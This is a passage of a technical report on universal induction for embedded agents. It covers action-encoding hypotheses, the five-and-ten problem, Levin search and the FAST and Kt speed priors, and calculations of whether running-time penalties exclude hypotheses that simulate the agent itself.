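| 20 | 0.09% | 0.009 |

H1 has a low weight because the agent went left 20 times in the past. The evidential rule raises that weight when the agent considers right, since H1 gave that action fifty times the probability that H2 did. Under the causal formula, which uses the weights from before the agent considers any action, H1 has only 0.002% of the weight and the agent values right at only 0.0002. An agent that updated on percepts alone would still give H1 16/17 of the weight and value right at 9.4.

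Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior for ordinary AIXI had to give the false threat most of the weight from the start. By contrast, H2 starts with a sixteenth of H1's weight and overtakes it only because of the agent's actions.

In the top row of the table, at the start, going right looks worth 9.99, so an agent that chose by these numbers would go right immediately, receive 10 and refute H2. Something else has to cause the first ten lefts. The designers might have run the agent through a fixed routine, or another hypothesis, since refuted, might have predicted more reward for going left. After the tenth left, nothing else is needed to keep the agent going left.

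Planning further ahead can also lead the agent to try going right. One step to the right loses 5 reward if H2 is true, but if H1 is true it gains an extra 5 at every step from then on. After 20 lefts, trying it is worthwhile for an agent that plans more than about 1,070 steps ahead, and each additional left almost doubles that horizon. In a slightly longer version of H2, however, going right ends all reward forever. No planning horizon then makes the step worthwhile once H1's share is below one half.

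The example also leaves out an obvious hypothesis, H3, in which the agent goes left 99% of the time and going right gives a reward of 10. H3 predicts the agent's actions as well as H2 does, so those actions never change the ratio between the two hypotheses' weights. If H3's prior weight is above about 1/32, the agent values going right at more than 5 and tries it, even after going left a million times. If H3 has half of H2's weight, the value of going right levels off at about 3.3 and the agent keeps going left. In the long run, the outcome therefore depends on which account of the reward for going right fits into the shorter program, among programs that predict the agent equally well.

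Wyeth and Hutter give a general result that explains why H3 matters. If the prior weight of each agent-environment pair is the product of a weight for the agent and a weight for the environment, facts about the agent carry no information about the world, and the mixture's predictions of percepts are essentially AIXI's. Counting actions as evidence does harm only if the prior ties beliefs about the agent to beliefs about its world. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior over histories does this. Under that prior, the agent's policy always carries some information about the environment, because a world is simpler to describe when the agent and other parts of it share code.

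The same saving could easily favour H2 over H3. A short program can predict a long run of lefts by having the agent take whichever side pays more and setting the payment for right to 0. It then needs no separate rule for the habit. A program in which right pays 10 needs an extra rule to make the agent keep choosing left. If this reasoning is correct, a joint prior tends to favour hypotheses in which the agent had good reasons for its actions, so the agent treats its own past choices as evidence that they were the best available. Nobody seems to have compared the program lengths for a realistic agent.

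A penalty on running time does nothing about H2, which runs as fast as H1. H2 needs only a biased coin and a list of two payments, because it encodes the agent's actions as a habit without simulating anything. A slower relative of H2 could run the agent's entire algorithm, allow a one-in-a-million chance of a fault at each step, and predict zero reward after any fault. If the agent's code makes this program 5,000 bits longer than H1, it needs about 5,020 steps to outweigh H1 in predicting what an untried action would bring. A speed prior might delay or prevent that, but H2 outweighed H1 on the same prediction after only ten steps.

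Wyeth's design uses a reflective oracle and never gives any finite history a probability of zero, so the division by zero can't occur, but he lists as an open problem how joint agents behave when learning drives the probability of some action very close to zero. He also describes an agent on an island that wants to reach another island. It could easily swim there, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. If it predicts its future actions instead of planning them, it may not trust itself to swim, and so never jump in or find out that it would have swum.

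Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough trust in itself behaves almost optimally in a deterministic world. He later marked the theorem as broken, because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. The agent in the left/right example underestimates the value of going right in the same way.

### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant describe a case very close to H2. An agent is confident that it almost always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, but then it would be insane, which would have many other bad consequences. If this is why the agent always goes left, they write, something has gone wrong. They use the case to show that a little uncertainty about its own actions doesn't ensure that an agent has reasonable expectations about the alternatives.

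Their main example, the five-and-ten problem, contains no probabilities. An agent that cares only about money chooses between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. The agent is a program with access to its own source code and to the code of its very simple universe, which pays out whatever the agent takes. It spends some time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

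If the search runs long enough, the agent takes the 5, even though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". Suppose that P has a proof. The agent then finds it, takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the 10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. So if P is provable, then P is true, and the agent's own proof system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the 5.

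Demski and Garrabrant call such a result a spurious proof. They admit that the example is slightly rigged, because the program takes the 5 when it finds a proof and otherwise takes the 10. An agent that looked for any proof about the results of its actions, starting with the shortest, would take the 10, since it is very easy to prove that each bill is worth its face value.

The agent that goes left and the agent that takes the 5 both pass up the better option because of a belief about an action they don't take, and not taking the action protects the belief. The first agent's belief, H2, is false and would be refuted by going right once, whereas the second agent's belief, P, is true and no observation could refute it. If someone forced the second agent to take the 10, it would receive 10, but this would only show that it was no longer running the program the proof was about.

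H2 needs a suitable prior and a run of lefts before it can control the choice, whereas the proof-based agent can go wrong at its first decision, even with complete knowledge of its world. More computation doesn't help the proof-based agent, because a longer search is what allows it to find the spurious proof. The left/right agent would do better with more data of the right kind, but its policy prevents it from collecting them.

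Limits on computation may not keep such errors out, even though the spurious proof appears only if the search lasts long enough. Demski and Garrabrant point out that spurious proofs can be short, and that they don't get much longer when the universe becomes harder to predict, because they don't require working out what the universe would do. If a complicated universe that provably behaves the same way replaces the simple one, the shortest proof about the two bills may well be spurious.

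H2 has the same advantage over H1. Its prediction that going right gives a reward of 0 takes the same small amount of code and time whatever is on the right. H1 has to compute the real consequences, and if that takes a long simulation, a speed prior would count the extra time against H1 even though it is true.

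## Choosing the running-time penalty

A speed prior penalizes true and false hypotheses alike for computation, so its designer has to decide how many computation steps should carry the same penalty as one extra bit of program length. The usual rate comes from universal search, an algorithm Leonid Levin devised in the early 1970s. Two speed priors build on universal search but use different rates.

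### Universal search

Levin's universal search is for problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be hard to find, such as factoring a large number or proving a theorem. Some program finds the solution quickly, but nobody knows which one, so the algorithm runs all programs and gives shorter ones more time. In phase n, it runs each program p of at most n bits for 2^(n−|p|) steps and checks its output. If no output passes, phase n + 1 starts over with twice as much time for each program.

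The number of programs grows exponentially with n, but the time for a phase stays within a simple limit. The programming language has to be one in which no program is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the numbers 2^(−|p|) add up to at most one, so the length of phase n is

$$\sum_{p\,:\,|p|\le n} 2^{\,n-|p|} \;=\; 2^n \sum_{p\,:\,|p|\le n} 2^{-|p|} \;\le\; 2^n$$

All the phases up to n together take fewer than 2^(n+1) steps, so the repeated restarts at most double this limit.

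Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, derives the guarantee that follows from this. If some program p* finds the solution and checks it in t* steps, universal search needs fewer than 2^(|p*|+1) · t* steps. This assumes that p* finishes exactly when its allotted time runs out. If it narrowly misses, it has to wait for the next phase, and the bound doubles. The factor in front of t* doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is as fast as the best program, up to a constant factor. In practice that factor is far too large, at about 10^30 for a program of 100 bits.

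Levin recounts the discovery of optimal search in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, an article based on a 2021 talk. His teacher Andrei Kolmogorov found the idea too abstract and was more interested in another of Levin's results, on how search problems reduce to one another. After Levin had trouble with the Soviet authorities, friends advised him to publish whatever he had, and he put both results into a short paper published in 1973.

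### Levin cost

A program p that needs t steps finishes in the first phase n for which 2^(n−|p|) is at least t. Taking logarithms, n has to be at least |p| + log₂ t. This sum is the Levin cost of the computation, and the lowest Levin cost among all programs that print a string x is written Kt(x):

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,p \text{ prints } x} \big(\,|p| + \log_2 t(p,x)\,\big)$$

An extra bit of length halves a program's share of every phase, which delays the result by one phase, as does doubling the running time. A 10-bit program that takes 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program that takes 32 steps therefore both finish in phase 20. Levin warns that each unnecessary bit a clumsy programming language adds to a program therefore doubles the search time.

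This penalty is mild because it grows only with the logarithm of the running time. Running for a trillion steps adds about 40 bits, and running for 10^30 steps adds about 100 bits, roughly the storage needed for a dozen characters of ordinary text. A penalty this small may not rule out a program that simulates the agent.

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, illustrate the trade-off with a curve that gives, for each time limit r, the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps. The curve starts near the length of x, because a program can always store x and print it, and drops whenever a longer limit allows a shorter but slower program. The program with the lowest Levin cost lies on this curve at a point where saving k more bits would take more than 2^k times as long.

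### From a search to a prior

Universal search stops as soon as it finds one solution, but a predictor needs a weight for every hypothesis that fits the observations. Neither universal search nor Levin cost supplies these weights directly. Levin contributed the search and the measure of cost, and almost thirty years later Schmidhuber (2002) used them in *The Speed Prior* to define a probability distribution for prediction, so the phrase "Levin's speed prior" merges two people's work. Schmidhuber objected that the Solomonoff prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

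Schmidhuber's starting point is a procedure called FAST, which is universal search without the check. It runs through the phases forever and prints whatever the programs print. Writing p →ᵢ x when program p prints x in phase i, he defined the speed prior as

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-i} \sum_{p \,\to_i\, x} 2^{-|p|}$$

A coin-tossing procedure gives nearly the same distribution. It tosses a coin until the first heads and, if this takes i tosses, sets a budget of 2^i steps. It then runs the machine, and each time the machine reads another bit of its program, the procedure tosses the coin to choose that bit and halves the budget. Large budgets are rare, and reading a long program uses up its budget.

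*Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, by Daniel Filan, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter, introduced a variant that applies Levin cost directly. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its Levin cost:

$$S_{Kt}(x) = \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

We call the two distributions the FAST prior and the Kt prior. Levin didn't propose the Kt prior, but it has a better claim to his name than the FAST prior does.

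To compare the two, Filan and colleagues rewrote Schmidhuber's definition program by program. A program p that needs t steps first prints x in phase |p| + log₂ t, rounded up. That phase has a weight of about 2^(−|p|)/t, and the definition multiplies it by another 2^(−|p|). The later phases, in which p prints x again, only double the total. Up to a constant factor, the result is

$$S_{\text{Fast}}(x) \approx \sum_{p \,\to\, x} \frac{2^{-2|p|}}{t(p,x)}$$

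The FAST prior therefore penalizes length twice but time only once. The following table shows the effect on three made-up programs that print the same string. Each program's penalty is the number of bits by which the prior reduces its weight, so the program with the lowest penalty ranks first.

| Program | Length | Steps | Solomonoff prior | FAST prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 bits | 2^65 (about 4 × 10^19) | 20 (1st) | 105 (2nd) | 85 (3rd) |
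| B | 30 bits | 2^40 (about 10^12) | 30 (2nd) | 100 (1st) | 70 (2nd) |
| C | 50 bits | 2^10 (1,024) | 50 (3rd) | 110 (3rd) | 60 (1st) |

A different program ranks first under each prior. Under the Kt prior, C has 2^25 (about 34 million) times the weight of A. Under the FAST prior, A has 32 times the weight of C, even though A takes more than 10^16 times as long to run.

To outweigh a slow program that is k bits shorter, a fast program must be more than 2^k times as fast under the Kt prior and more than 4^k times as fast under the FAST prior. For k = 30, these factors are about 10^9 and 10^18. The FAST prior, which is the original speed prior, is therefore more lenient towards short, slow programs. A program that runs the agent's algorithm may well be short and slow, so the Kt prior looks like the better choice for excluding it.

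### What happens as the history grows

The running time t(p, x) is how long p takes to print the whole history x, so it increases with every observation. The ratio between the weights of two programs that both predict every bit correctly is fixed under the Solomonoff prior, but under a speed prior it can change if one program's running time grows faster than the other's.

If a program p prints the first n symbols of a sequence within f(n) steps, and g is any function that grows faster than f, then the programs that need more than g(n) steps make up a vanishing share of the total weight as n increases. Schmidhuber proved this for the FAST prior, and Filan and colleagues proved it for the Kt prior. Under the Kt prior, the slow programs together have at most 1/g(n) of weight, and p alone has at least 2^(−|p|)/f(n). The slow programs' share is therefore at most 2^|p| · f(n)/g(n), which tends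 to zero.

This is the most encouraging result so far for someone who wants to exclude action-encoding hypotheses, but it has two limits. The first is that it may take a very long history to work. Suppose a fast program needs 1,000n steps to output n symbols, and a slow one is 30 bits shorter but needs n² steps. Calculating from the weights shows that the fast program catches up with the slow one in weight after about a trillion symbols under the Kt prior, and after about 10^21 under the FAST prior.

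The theorem also requires the hypotheses' running times to grow at different rates. If one hypothesis takes a thousand times as long as another at every step, its penalty stays at about 10 bits however many observations follow. Being 10 bits shorter would cancel that penalty. Christiano's Models 1 and 2 share a simulation, so their running times may differ by even less than a factor of a thousand.

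Both priors also assign a total probability at most proportional to 1/t to the strings that no program can print within t steps. This limits how much weight a speed prior can give to slow worlds as a group. But a single observed history also has a tiny probability, and predictions depend on how much weight the slow programs have relative to the fast ones that print the same history.

### How well the priors predict

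A penalty on time would be a poor remedy if it stopped the agent from learning about its world. Filan and colleagues showed that the Kt prior still learns well, provided that the world is not too hard to compute. Their theorem covers any source of data, random or not, whose probabilities some algorithm can estimate up to a constant factor in polynomial time (the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the string). Each prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. If a predictor that knows the source has an expected loss of L over n predictions, the expected loss of a predictor that uses the Kt prior is at most

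$$L + 2D_n + 2\sqrt{L\,D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

L can't exceed n, so the extra loss is at most of order √(n log n). If the source is deterministic, L is zero and the predictor makes only about log n errors.

The Solomonoff prior has a bound of the same form, but with D below a constant. The logarithm appears because a speed prior penalizes the true program for its running time. For a program that needs n² steps, the penalty is about 20 bits after a thousand observations and about 40 bits after a million. The penalty grows without limit, but slowly enough that errors remain rare.

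Filan and colleagues proved a weaker result for the FAST prior. It too makes only about log n errors on a sequence that a deterministic program can print in polynomial time, but their proof doesn't extend to random sources, because the FAST prior penalizes length twice. A program that prints a thousand tosses of a fair coin has to contain those thousand bits. Under the Kt prior, the tosses therefore get a weight of roughly 2^(−1,000), which is the right probability apart from the time penalty. Under the FAST prior, the same program has a weight of roughly 2^(−2,000). In general, the proof shows only that the prior is at least the square of the true probability, divided by a polynomial. The resulting bound on the loss grows in proportion to n, which is no better than having no bound.

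A rough calculation, which is not in the paper, suggests that the squares could make an agent overconfident. Suppose they carried over directly to the predictions, and the source prints 1 with probability 0.7. The two symbols would then have weights in the ratio of 0.49 to 0.09, and the predictor would expect a 1 with probability 0.84. It would still guess the likelier symbol, so it wouldn't make more errors. But an agent multiplies probabilities by rewards, and one that mistook a 70% chance for an 84% chance would accept bad bets.

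Filan, Leike and Hutter suspect that the guarantee for random sources fails for the FAST prior, but they left the question open, and no later paper seems to have settled it. A designer who expects the agent's world to be noisy therefore has a second reason to choose the Kt prior. The abstract of the conference version of *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* lists all of the FAST prior's predictive properties as open, but the fuller version contains the proof for deterministic sequences.

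### How long the priors take to compute

Unlike the Solomonoff prior, both speed priors are computable to any desired accuracy. An algorithm can do this by running the phases of FAST, adding up the weights of the programs that have printed x, and stopping when the remaining programs can add little to the total. Filan and colleagues calculated how long this takes.

| | FAST prior | Kt prior |
|---|---|---|
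| Any string of length n | exponential time | doubly exponential time |
| A string from a sequence computable in polynomial time | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Proven to learn random sources | no | yes, if estimable in polynomial time |

The times in the table are upper limits, and how far they could come down is unknown. The Kt prior does worse because of long programs that run quickly. After k phases of FAST, the weight still missing from the FAST prior is at most 2^(−k). For the Kt prior, the missing weight could include 2^(k+1) programs of k + 1 bits, each of which might take only the k + 1 steps needed to read its bits. Together they could contribute 1/(k + 1). To bring the missing weight below one in a million, 20 phases are enough for the FAST prior. Filan and colleagues count steps more cautiously than the Kraft inequality requires, because they run every string of bits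 as the possible beginning of a program. By their formula, the 20 phases take about 40 million steps. The corresponding bound for the Kt prior requires about two million phases, and the number of steps has more than 600,000 digits.

The prior that penalizes running time more heavily relative to program length has the better guarantee for noisy worlds, but it is also harder to compute.

No algorithm can compute either prior in polynomial time for all strings, even approximately. The proof uses the same contradiction that rules out computing the Solomonoff prior. If such an algorithm existed, a sequence built to defeat its predictions would be computable in polynomial time, so the predictor would have to learn that sequence with only about log n errors.

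A predictor that computes the Kt prior faithfully is, in the worst case, too slow to belong to the class of sources that it is certain to learn, and a world that contains such a predictor may fall outside the class too. This is a milder form of AIXI's exclusion from its own hypotheses. With the FAST prior, if a program prints the sequence in f(n) steps, where f is a polynomial, the predictor needs at most about n⁴ · f(n) · log n steps for its next prediction. In such a world, the predictor's own behaviour is computable in polynomial time, so the prior penalises a hypothesis that simulates the predictor more heavily but can still learn it.

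### Charging an agent's hypotheses

Both speed priors are distributions over sequences, whereas AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take actions as input. Filan and colleagues suggest generalising the Kt prior to a mixture of probability distributions, each discounted by the time it takes to compute. They expect similar bounds on the loss if the distributions are computable in polynomial time, but they don't know how hard the mixture itself would be to compute. Applied to an agent with history h, the idea would give a program q that has reproduced all the percepts so far the weight

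$$w(q \mid h) \;\propto\; \frac{2^{-|q|}}{t(q,h)}$$

where t(q, h) is the time that q needs to print the percepts in h when it receives the actions in h. This formula and the rest of this discussion of agents are an extrapolation from the published definitions, not a result from the literature.

The formula penalizes a program only for the time it takes to compute the history so far. Adding a factor of 1/t to AIXI's planning rule would make the penalty depend on the action being considered, because that rule also runs each program on actions the agent hasn't taken yet. Suppose two programs have each used a million steps so far, and the agent considers an action it has never taken. The first program computes the real consequences in a billion steps. The second takes a thousand steps to print a reward of zero from then on. For that action, the first program loses 10 bits relative to the second,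 only because the real consequences take longer to compute. Such an agent would be biased against actions with complicated results.

Penalizing future steps would also reduce the total weight on all possible futures. A program whose running time is proportional to the length of the history loses half its weight when the history doubles in length. The lost weight acts as a prediction that the history has ended, like the weight of programs that stop printing under the Solomonoff prior. Penalizing only past steps avoids both problems and keeps the weights the same for every action under consideration, as in ordinary AIXI.

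### Sampling instead of summing

The times in the table rule out an exact calculation for any realistic history. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, June 2026) shows that a learner can sometimes use random samples from a universal distribution instead of adding up weights. In the paper, a learner receives T items one after another and guesses a yes-or-no label for each. An unknown random process produces the items, which may depend on each other in any way, as long as some program can generate them within a fixed polynomial time. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class. The class must have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of items that its rules can label in every possible combination.

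Voitovych and colleagues' algorithm draws complete artificial histories from a universal simulator and uses them to choose its guesses. The simulator is a single distribution that assigns some probability to every process within the time limit. The proportion of wrong guesses tends to zero, at a rate that depends on the length of the shortest program that generates the items within the time limit. They compare this to Levin's search, since not knowing the process in advance puts the algorithm at a limited disadvantage.

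The price can still be large. If the learner draws N histories and the simulator's distribution differs from the true process by d bits (measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the expected extra code length from using the wrong distribution), the main term in their bound on the number of errors is

$$\frac{T\,d}{\log\!\left(1 + N/T\right)}$$

Ignoring constant factors, if d = 100 and the learner draws T² histories, the bound falls below T, and so becomes informative, only when T exceeds 2^100. The trade-off between samples and errors has also been proved essentially unavoidable for a learner that can only draw complete histories.

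A learner would do far better if it could have the simulator continue the history it has seen. Its errors would then grow only like the square root of T, and it would do almost as well as the best rule in the class even if the labels followed none of them. But continuing a given history is hard for the universal simulator if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and nearly all of modern cryptography relies on the assumption that they do. An agent that plans needs these continuations, because it has to predict what will follow from its own past. The theorem also assumes that the labelling rule is fixed in advance and doesn't depend on the learner's guesses, so it doesn't cover an agent whose actions change its surroundings.

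Other algorithms face the same difficulty. In *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026) survey the conditions under which prediction by short, fast programs is feasible. Learning from every source that an efficient program can sample is intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures, though narrower classes of sources are more promising. They also point out that a time limit breaks some familiar rules of the theory. Without a limit, the length of the shortest program for two strings together equals, up to a small error, the length for the first plus the length for the second given the first. This can fail when there is a time limit, so we can't assume that the description length of a joint model divides into a part for the agent and a part for its world.

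### Learning a universal prior from data

Another way to avoid the calculation is to train a neural network to imitate the result. An ideal network, trained to predict data from many sources drawn at random from a prior, makes the same predictions as a Bayesian mixture with that prior. Real networks fall short of this, and Li and Teng (2026) ask in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much harm the shortfall does. They measure it by η, the average number of extra bits the network would need to encode a sequence from the mixture.

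The network's extra squared error, averaged over all sources and weighted by the prior, is at most about 0.7η. But the extra error for a single source of weight w can be of order η/w, and Li and Teng proved that this is tight. Under a Solomonoff-style prior, the error can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the source's shortest program.

The proof constructs a bad network explicitly. It takes a history that is certain under one particular source but has only a small probability q under the mixture. It then replaces the network's next N predictions after this history with coin tosses and leaves the rest unchanged. This adds at most qN bits to the average loss, because the history almost never occurs in training. If q is 2^(−30) and the allowance η is a thousandth of a bit, more than a million predictions in a row can be coin tosses without exceeding the allowance.

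Neither of these learners weights programs as a speed prior does. In Li and Teng's main application, the weights depend on program length alone. They also describe an earlier scheme that trains networks on the output of randomly chosen programs of limited length and running time. The universal simulator of Voitovych and colleagues likewise has a fixed time limit. A speed prior lowers a program's weight gradually as its running time increases. With a fixed limit of a million steps, by contrast, a program that takes 900,000 steps has the same weight as one of the same length that takes 90, and a program that takes 1,100,000 steps has none.

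The slope of the running-time penalty would not be hard to restore. One could choose a program by tossing coins, run it until it has printed a sequence of the required length, and keep the output with probability 1/t, where t is the number of steps taken. The training data would then follow the Kt prior. Schmidhuber's coin game samples from the FAST prior even more directly. Its expected running time is infinite because each doubling of the budget halves its probability, but if one discards budgets above 2^40 steps, the average budget is 40 steps. Li and Teng proved their upper bounds for any countable collection of sources with positive weights, so the bounds would also apply to such data. With weights of 2^(−|p|)/t, the worst-case error η/w doubles whenever the source's running time doubles.

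The right training data would still not guarantee correct predictions for untried actions. If an agent has gone left a million times, a history in which it then goes right may have a very small probability under the mixture, and a small η barely constrains what a network predicts after such a history. The mixture might give the action-encoding hypothesis hardly any weight there, but the predictions of a network that imitates the mixture almost perfectly on average depend on incidental details of its training.

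## Calculating the charge for simulating the agent

A speed prior rules out an action-encoding hypothesis only if the hypothesis loses more weight for its running time than it gains from being short. Under the Kt prior, which divides each program's weight by the number of steps it takes, the two effects add up in bits. Suppose the action-encoding hypothesis has length ℓ_E and running time t_E, and a rival that takes the agent's actions as input has length ℓ_I and running time t_I. The prior then favours the rival by

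$$(\ell_E - \ell_I) + \log_2 \frac{t_E}{t_I}$$

bits. If the total is 10, the rival has about a thousand times the weight. If it is negative, the action-encoding hypothesis is ahead. Under the FAST prior, the difference in length counts twice and the difference in time still counts once.

No published work seems to do this calculation for programs that simulate the agent. The calculations below are this report's own. They use published definitions and theorems, but their round figures are assumptions.

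### World models that contain the agent's computer

Christiano's Models 1 and 2 both simulate the computer inside the box, but Model 1 then overwrites the computer's output with the action it has received as input, so it does slightly more computation. If the overwriting adds one step for every billion steps of simulation, the speed prior penalizes Model 1 by about a billionth of a bit more than Model 2. Because the prior penalizes both models for simulating the agent, Model 2 keeps its advantage of 10,000 bits.

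A faster version of Model 1 is easy to describe. It leaves the inside of the box empty and puts the input directly on the output wire. If the agent's computer takes T_agent steps to simulate and everything else takes T_rest, this hollow-box model gains

$$\log_2 \frac{T_{\text{agent}} + T_{\text{rest}}}{T_{\text{rest}}} = \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{T_{\text{agent}}}{T_{\text{rest}}}\right)$$

bits on Model 2. If the agent takes a billion times as long to simulate as the rest of the universe, the gain is 30 bits, and Model 2 is still 9,970 bits ahead. To make up the full 10,000 bits, the agent would have to take about 10^3,010 times as long as everything else.

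Even a factor of a billion is far too high for a physical simulation. A program that simulates the physics of every cubic centimetre does about as much computation for a litre of circuitry as for a litre of anything else. If the box holds one litre and its simulated surroundings a million, the hollow-box model gains about a millionth of a bit. A real computer also warms the air and draws current, so the hollow-box model would get some details wrong that Model 2 gets right. Christiano's example avoids this problem only by assuming that the box is sealed.

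More powerful hardware wouldn't raise the charge enough either. A machine that had performed 10^18 operations a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^35 operations, and the charge for repeating them all is 118 bits. If each operation took 10^30 steps to simulate, that would add another 100 bits. The total would still be less than the bits needed to locate the output wire, even if a clever program could do that with 500 bits instead of 10,000.

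The result changes if the world model is coarse. A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* compared a more plausible kind of world model to Hashlife, which runs Conway's Game of Life quickly by looking up patterns it has already computed. Such a model would describe nearby objects by their approximate shapes and materials, and include molecular detail only where necessary. The agent's own computer would eventually appear in it as one object among others, and the model could describe it as a warm metal box and leave out the computation inside.

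Most of the change comes from program length. Let S again be the number of bits a program needs to connect its input to its world, and let G be the number it needs to generate the agent's actions. G is zero in a full physical simulation but not in a coarse model. The table assumes that S is 100 and G is 5,000 for a model of a single room.

| World model | From length (G − S) | From running time | Total in favour of using the input |
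|---|---|---|---|
| Full physics, computer simulated in both models | −10,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| Full physics, hollow box, agent a billion times slower than the rest | −10,000 | +30 | −9,970 |
| Coarse model of a room, agent a billion times slower than the rest | +4,900 | +30 | +4,930 |

In the room, the penalty for running time helps the model that was already favored. With these figures, it changes the outcome only when S exceeds G by less than 30 bits, which should be uncommon. If a world model has to include the agent's computation to predict the percepts, G is small, but the action-as-input model has to run the same computation and saves no time. If the world model can leave the computation out, the action-as-input model is faster, but the other model already needs extra bits for the agent's program.

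An agent that has read its own source code is an exception. The code was among its percepts, so every surviving hypothesis must already contain it, and an action-encoding hypothesis needs only a short extra instruction to run it. Suppose that this instruction takes 60 bits, that the rival hypothesis needs 80 bits to connect the input, and that running the agent takes a billion times as long as everything else. The Solomonoff prior then gives the action-encoding hypothesis about a million times the weight of its rival. The Kt prior, with its penalty for running time, gives it only about a thousandth of the rival's weight, as the designer hoped. The FAST prior doubles the 20-bit difference in length, so it would still favour the wrong hypothesis by 10 bits.

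### Searches with a finite budget

So far, hypotheses could run for any length of time, but a real agent has to limit how long they run. Soares pointed out that an inductor with fixed limits on length and time can't include itself among its hypotheses. An exchange on the forum post *World-models containing self-models* shows how far those limits fall short of what including itself would require.

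The post's author, whom the commenters call Daniel, thought that computable agents should have little trouble learning models of themselves along with the rest of the world. He considered an agent that learns which state follows from each state and action, and plans by building a tree of possible action sequences. One action brings a moderately large reward but forces the agent to do nothing for the rest of the episode. The agent correctly learns what doing nothing leads to, but it still plans as if it could choose freely after taking that action. Daniel's remedy was to add a second model that predicts the next state from the current state alone, and so implicitly predicts the agent's choices.

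A commenter, Jessica, replied that this remedy leaves out the agent's inner workings. If a property of the agent's source code affected what happened, the agent couldn't learn this before running the relevant code. She also explained why it is hard for the agent to have a more detailed self-model. Suppose the agent tries every hypothesis of up to l bits for up to t steps. There are about 2^l such hypotheses, so the agent needs about 2^l · t steps, while a hypothesis meant to reason about the agent has only t. With l = 50 and t = one million, the agent takes about 10^21 steps, but a hypothesis that simulates it one step at a time has to stop after one million.

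Universal search shares out its time differently, but self-simulation fails there too. In phase n, a program h of length |h| gets 2^(n−|h|) steps, while the whole phase can take 2^n. If h needs at least one step for each step it simulates, it falls short by a factor of about

$$\frac{2^{n}}{2^{\,n-|h|}} = 2^{|h|}$$

The exact factor depends on how many other programs stop early, but h can never finish, because its own run is only part of the phase it has to simulate. In phase 70, a 50-bit program gets about a million of the 10^21 steps, and a 5,000-bit program doesn't run at all.

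A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* worried that a computable version of AIXI would loop forever, because the agent would run a hypothesis h that simulates the agent, the simulated agent would run h, and so on. With a time budget, the outermost copy of h runs out of time during the simulation, and the agent moves on to the next program.

The cut-off excludes h by giving it a weight of zero, which no amount of evidence can raise. The logarithmic penalty alone would add only 70 bits for repeating the 2^70 steps of the phase, giving h a Levin cost of 50 + 70 = 120 bits and a weight of 2^(−120). An agent that counts its own actions as evidence would double that weight, relative to a hypothesis that treats those actions as coin tosses, each time h correctly predicted a choice between two buttons. About 120 correct predictions would make up for both the length and the time.

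A designer who only wants to exclude exact self-simulation can therefore do so with a budget, whatever the slope of the penalty. The same budget excludes Christiano's Model 1, which simulates the same computer, and leaves only models that omit that computer. It also excludes exact models of any other agent with equal computing power. Jessica doubted that reflective oracles could help with this. An agent with such an oracle can look up the probabilities of a smarter agent's actions, but she saw no obvious equivalent for an agent with limited time. Another comment proposed "optimal predictors" for that role, but added that they are tools for analysis, not algorithms.

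Memory also imposes a limit. *Embedded World-Models*, an introduction to the subject from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that an agent that models its environment in every detail must also model itself in every detail, which requires a self-model as big as the whole agent. That size is the space the self-model occupies while it runs. The program that generates it can be short, and neither of the two speed priors charges for memory directly.

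Daniel thought that, given enough evidence, a bounded system should eventually be able to reach any computable hypothesis, including an arbitrarily precise model of itself. A growing budget partly achieves this. If the agent runs universal search up to phase 1 on its first turn, up to phase 2 on its second, and so on, its first m turns together take fewer than 2^(m+2) steps. On turn k, the program h gets 2^(k−|h|) steps in the last phase, enough to reproduce every action up to turn k − |h| − 2. A 50-bit self-simulation therefore stays 52 turns behind. It passes every test on the agent's old actions but never finishes in time to predict the next one. This agent also soon becomes impossible to run, since turn 100 could take more than 10^30 steps.

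Daniel and Jessica agreed in the end that the underlying problem is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the results of computations that one can't carry out.

### Believing a model without running it

People accept many theories whose consequences they could never fully compute, so limited computation doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can believe. In *AIXI and Existential Despair*, Christiano asks whether a bounded agent could still avoid accepting Model 2 because it can't check the model.

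The agent can't run all of Model 2's simulation to check its predictions, because the agent is itself part of the simulated universe. It can easily check Model 1's account of the output wire, because the signal on the wire matches the action the agent just chose at nearly every step. It has time to work out only a few of the signals that Model 2 predicts, and must estimate how likely Model 2 is to be right about the rest. Each unchecked signal lowers Model 2's probability. Although Model 1 is much longer, it leaves less of the data unexplained and may therefore end up more probable.

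The following arithmetic, which is not in Christiano's post, shows how quickly this could happen. If the agent gives Model 2 a 50% chance of being right about each unchecked signal, Model 2 loses one bit per signal, and its advantage of 10,000 bits is gone after 10,000 signals. If the agent gives it a 99.9% chance, the advantage lasts for almost seven million signals, but any fixed chance of error eventually uses it up.

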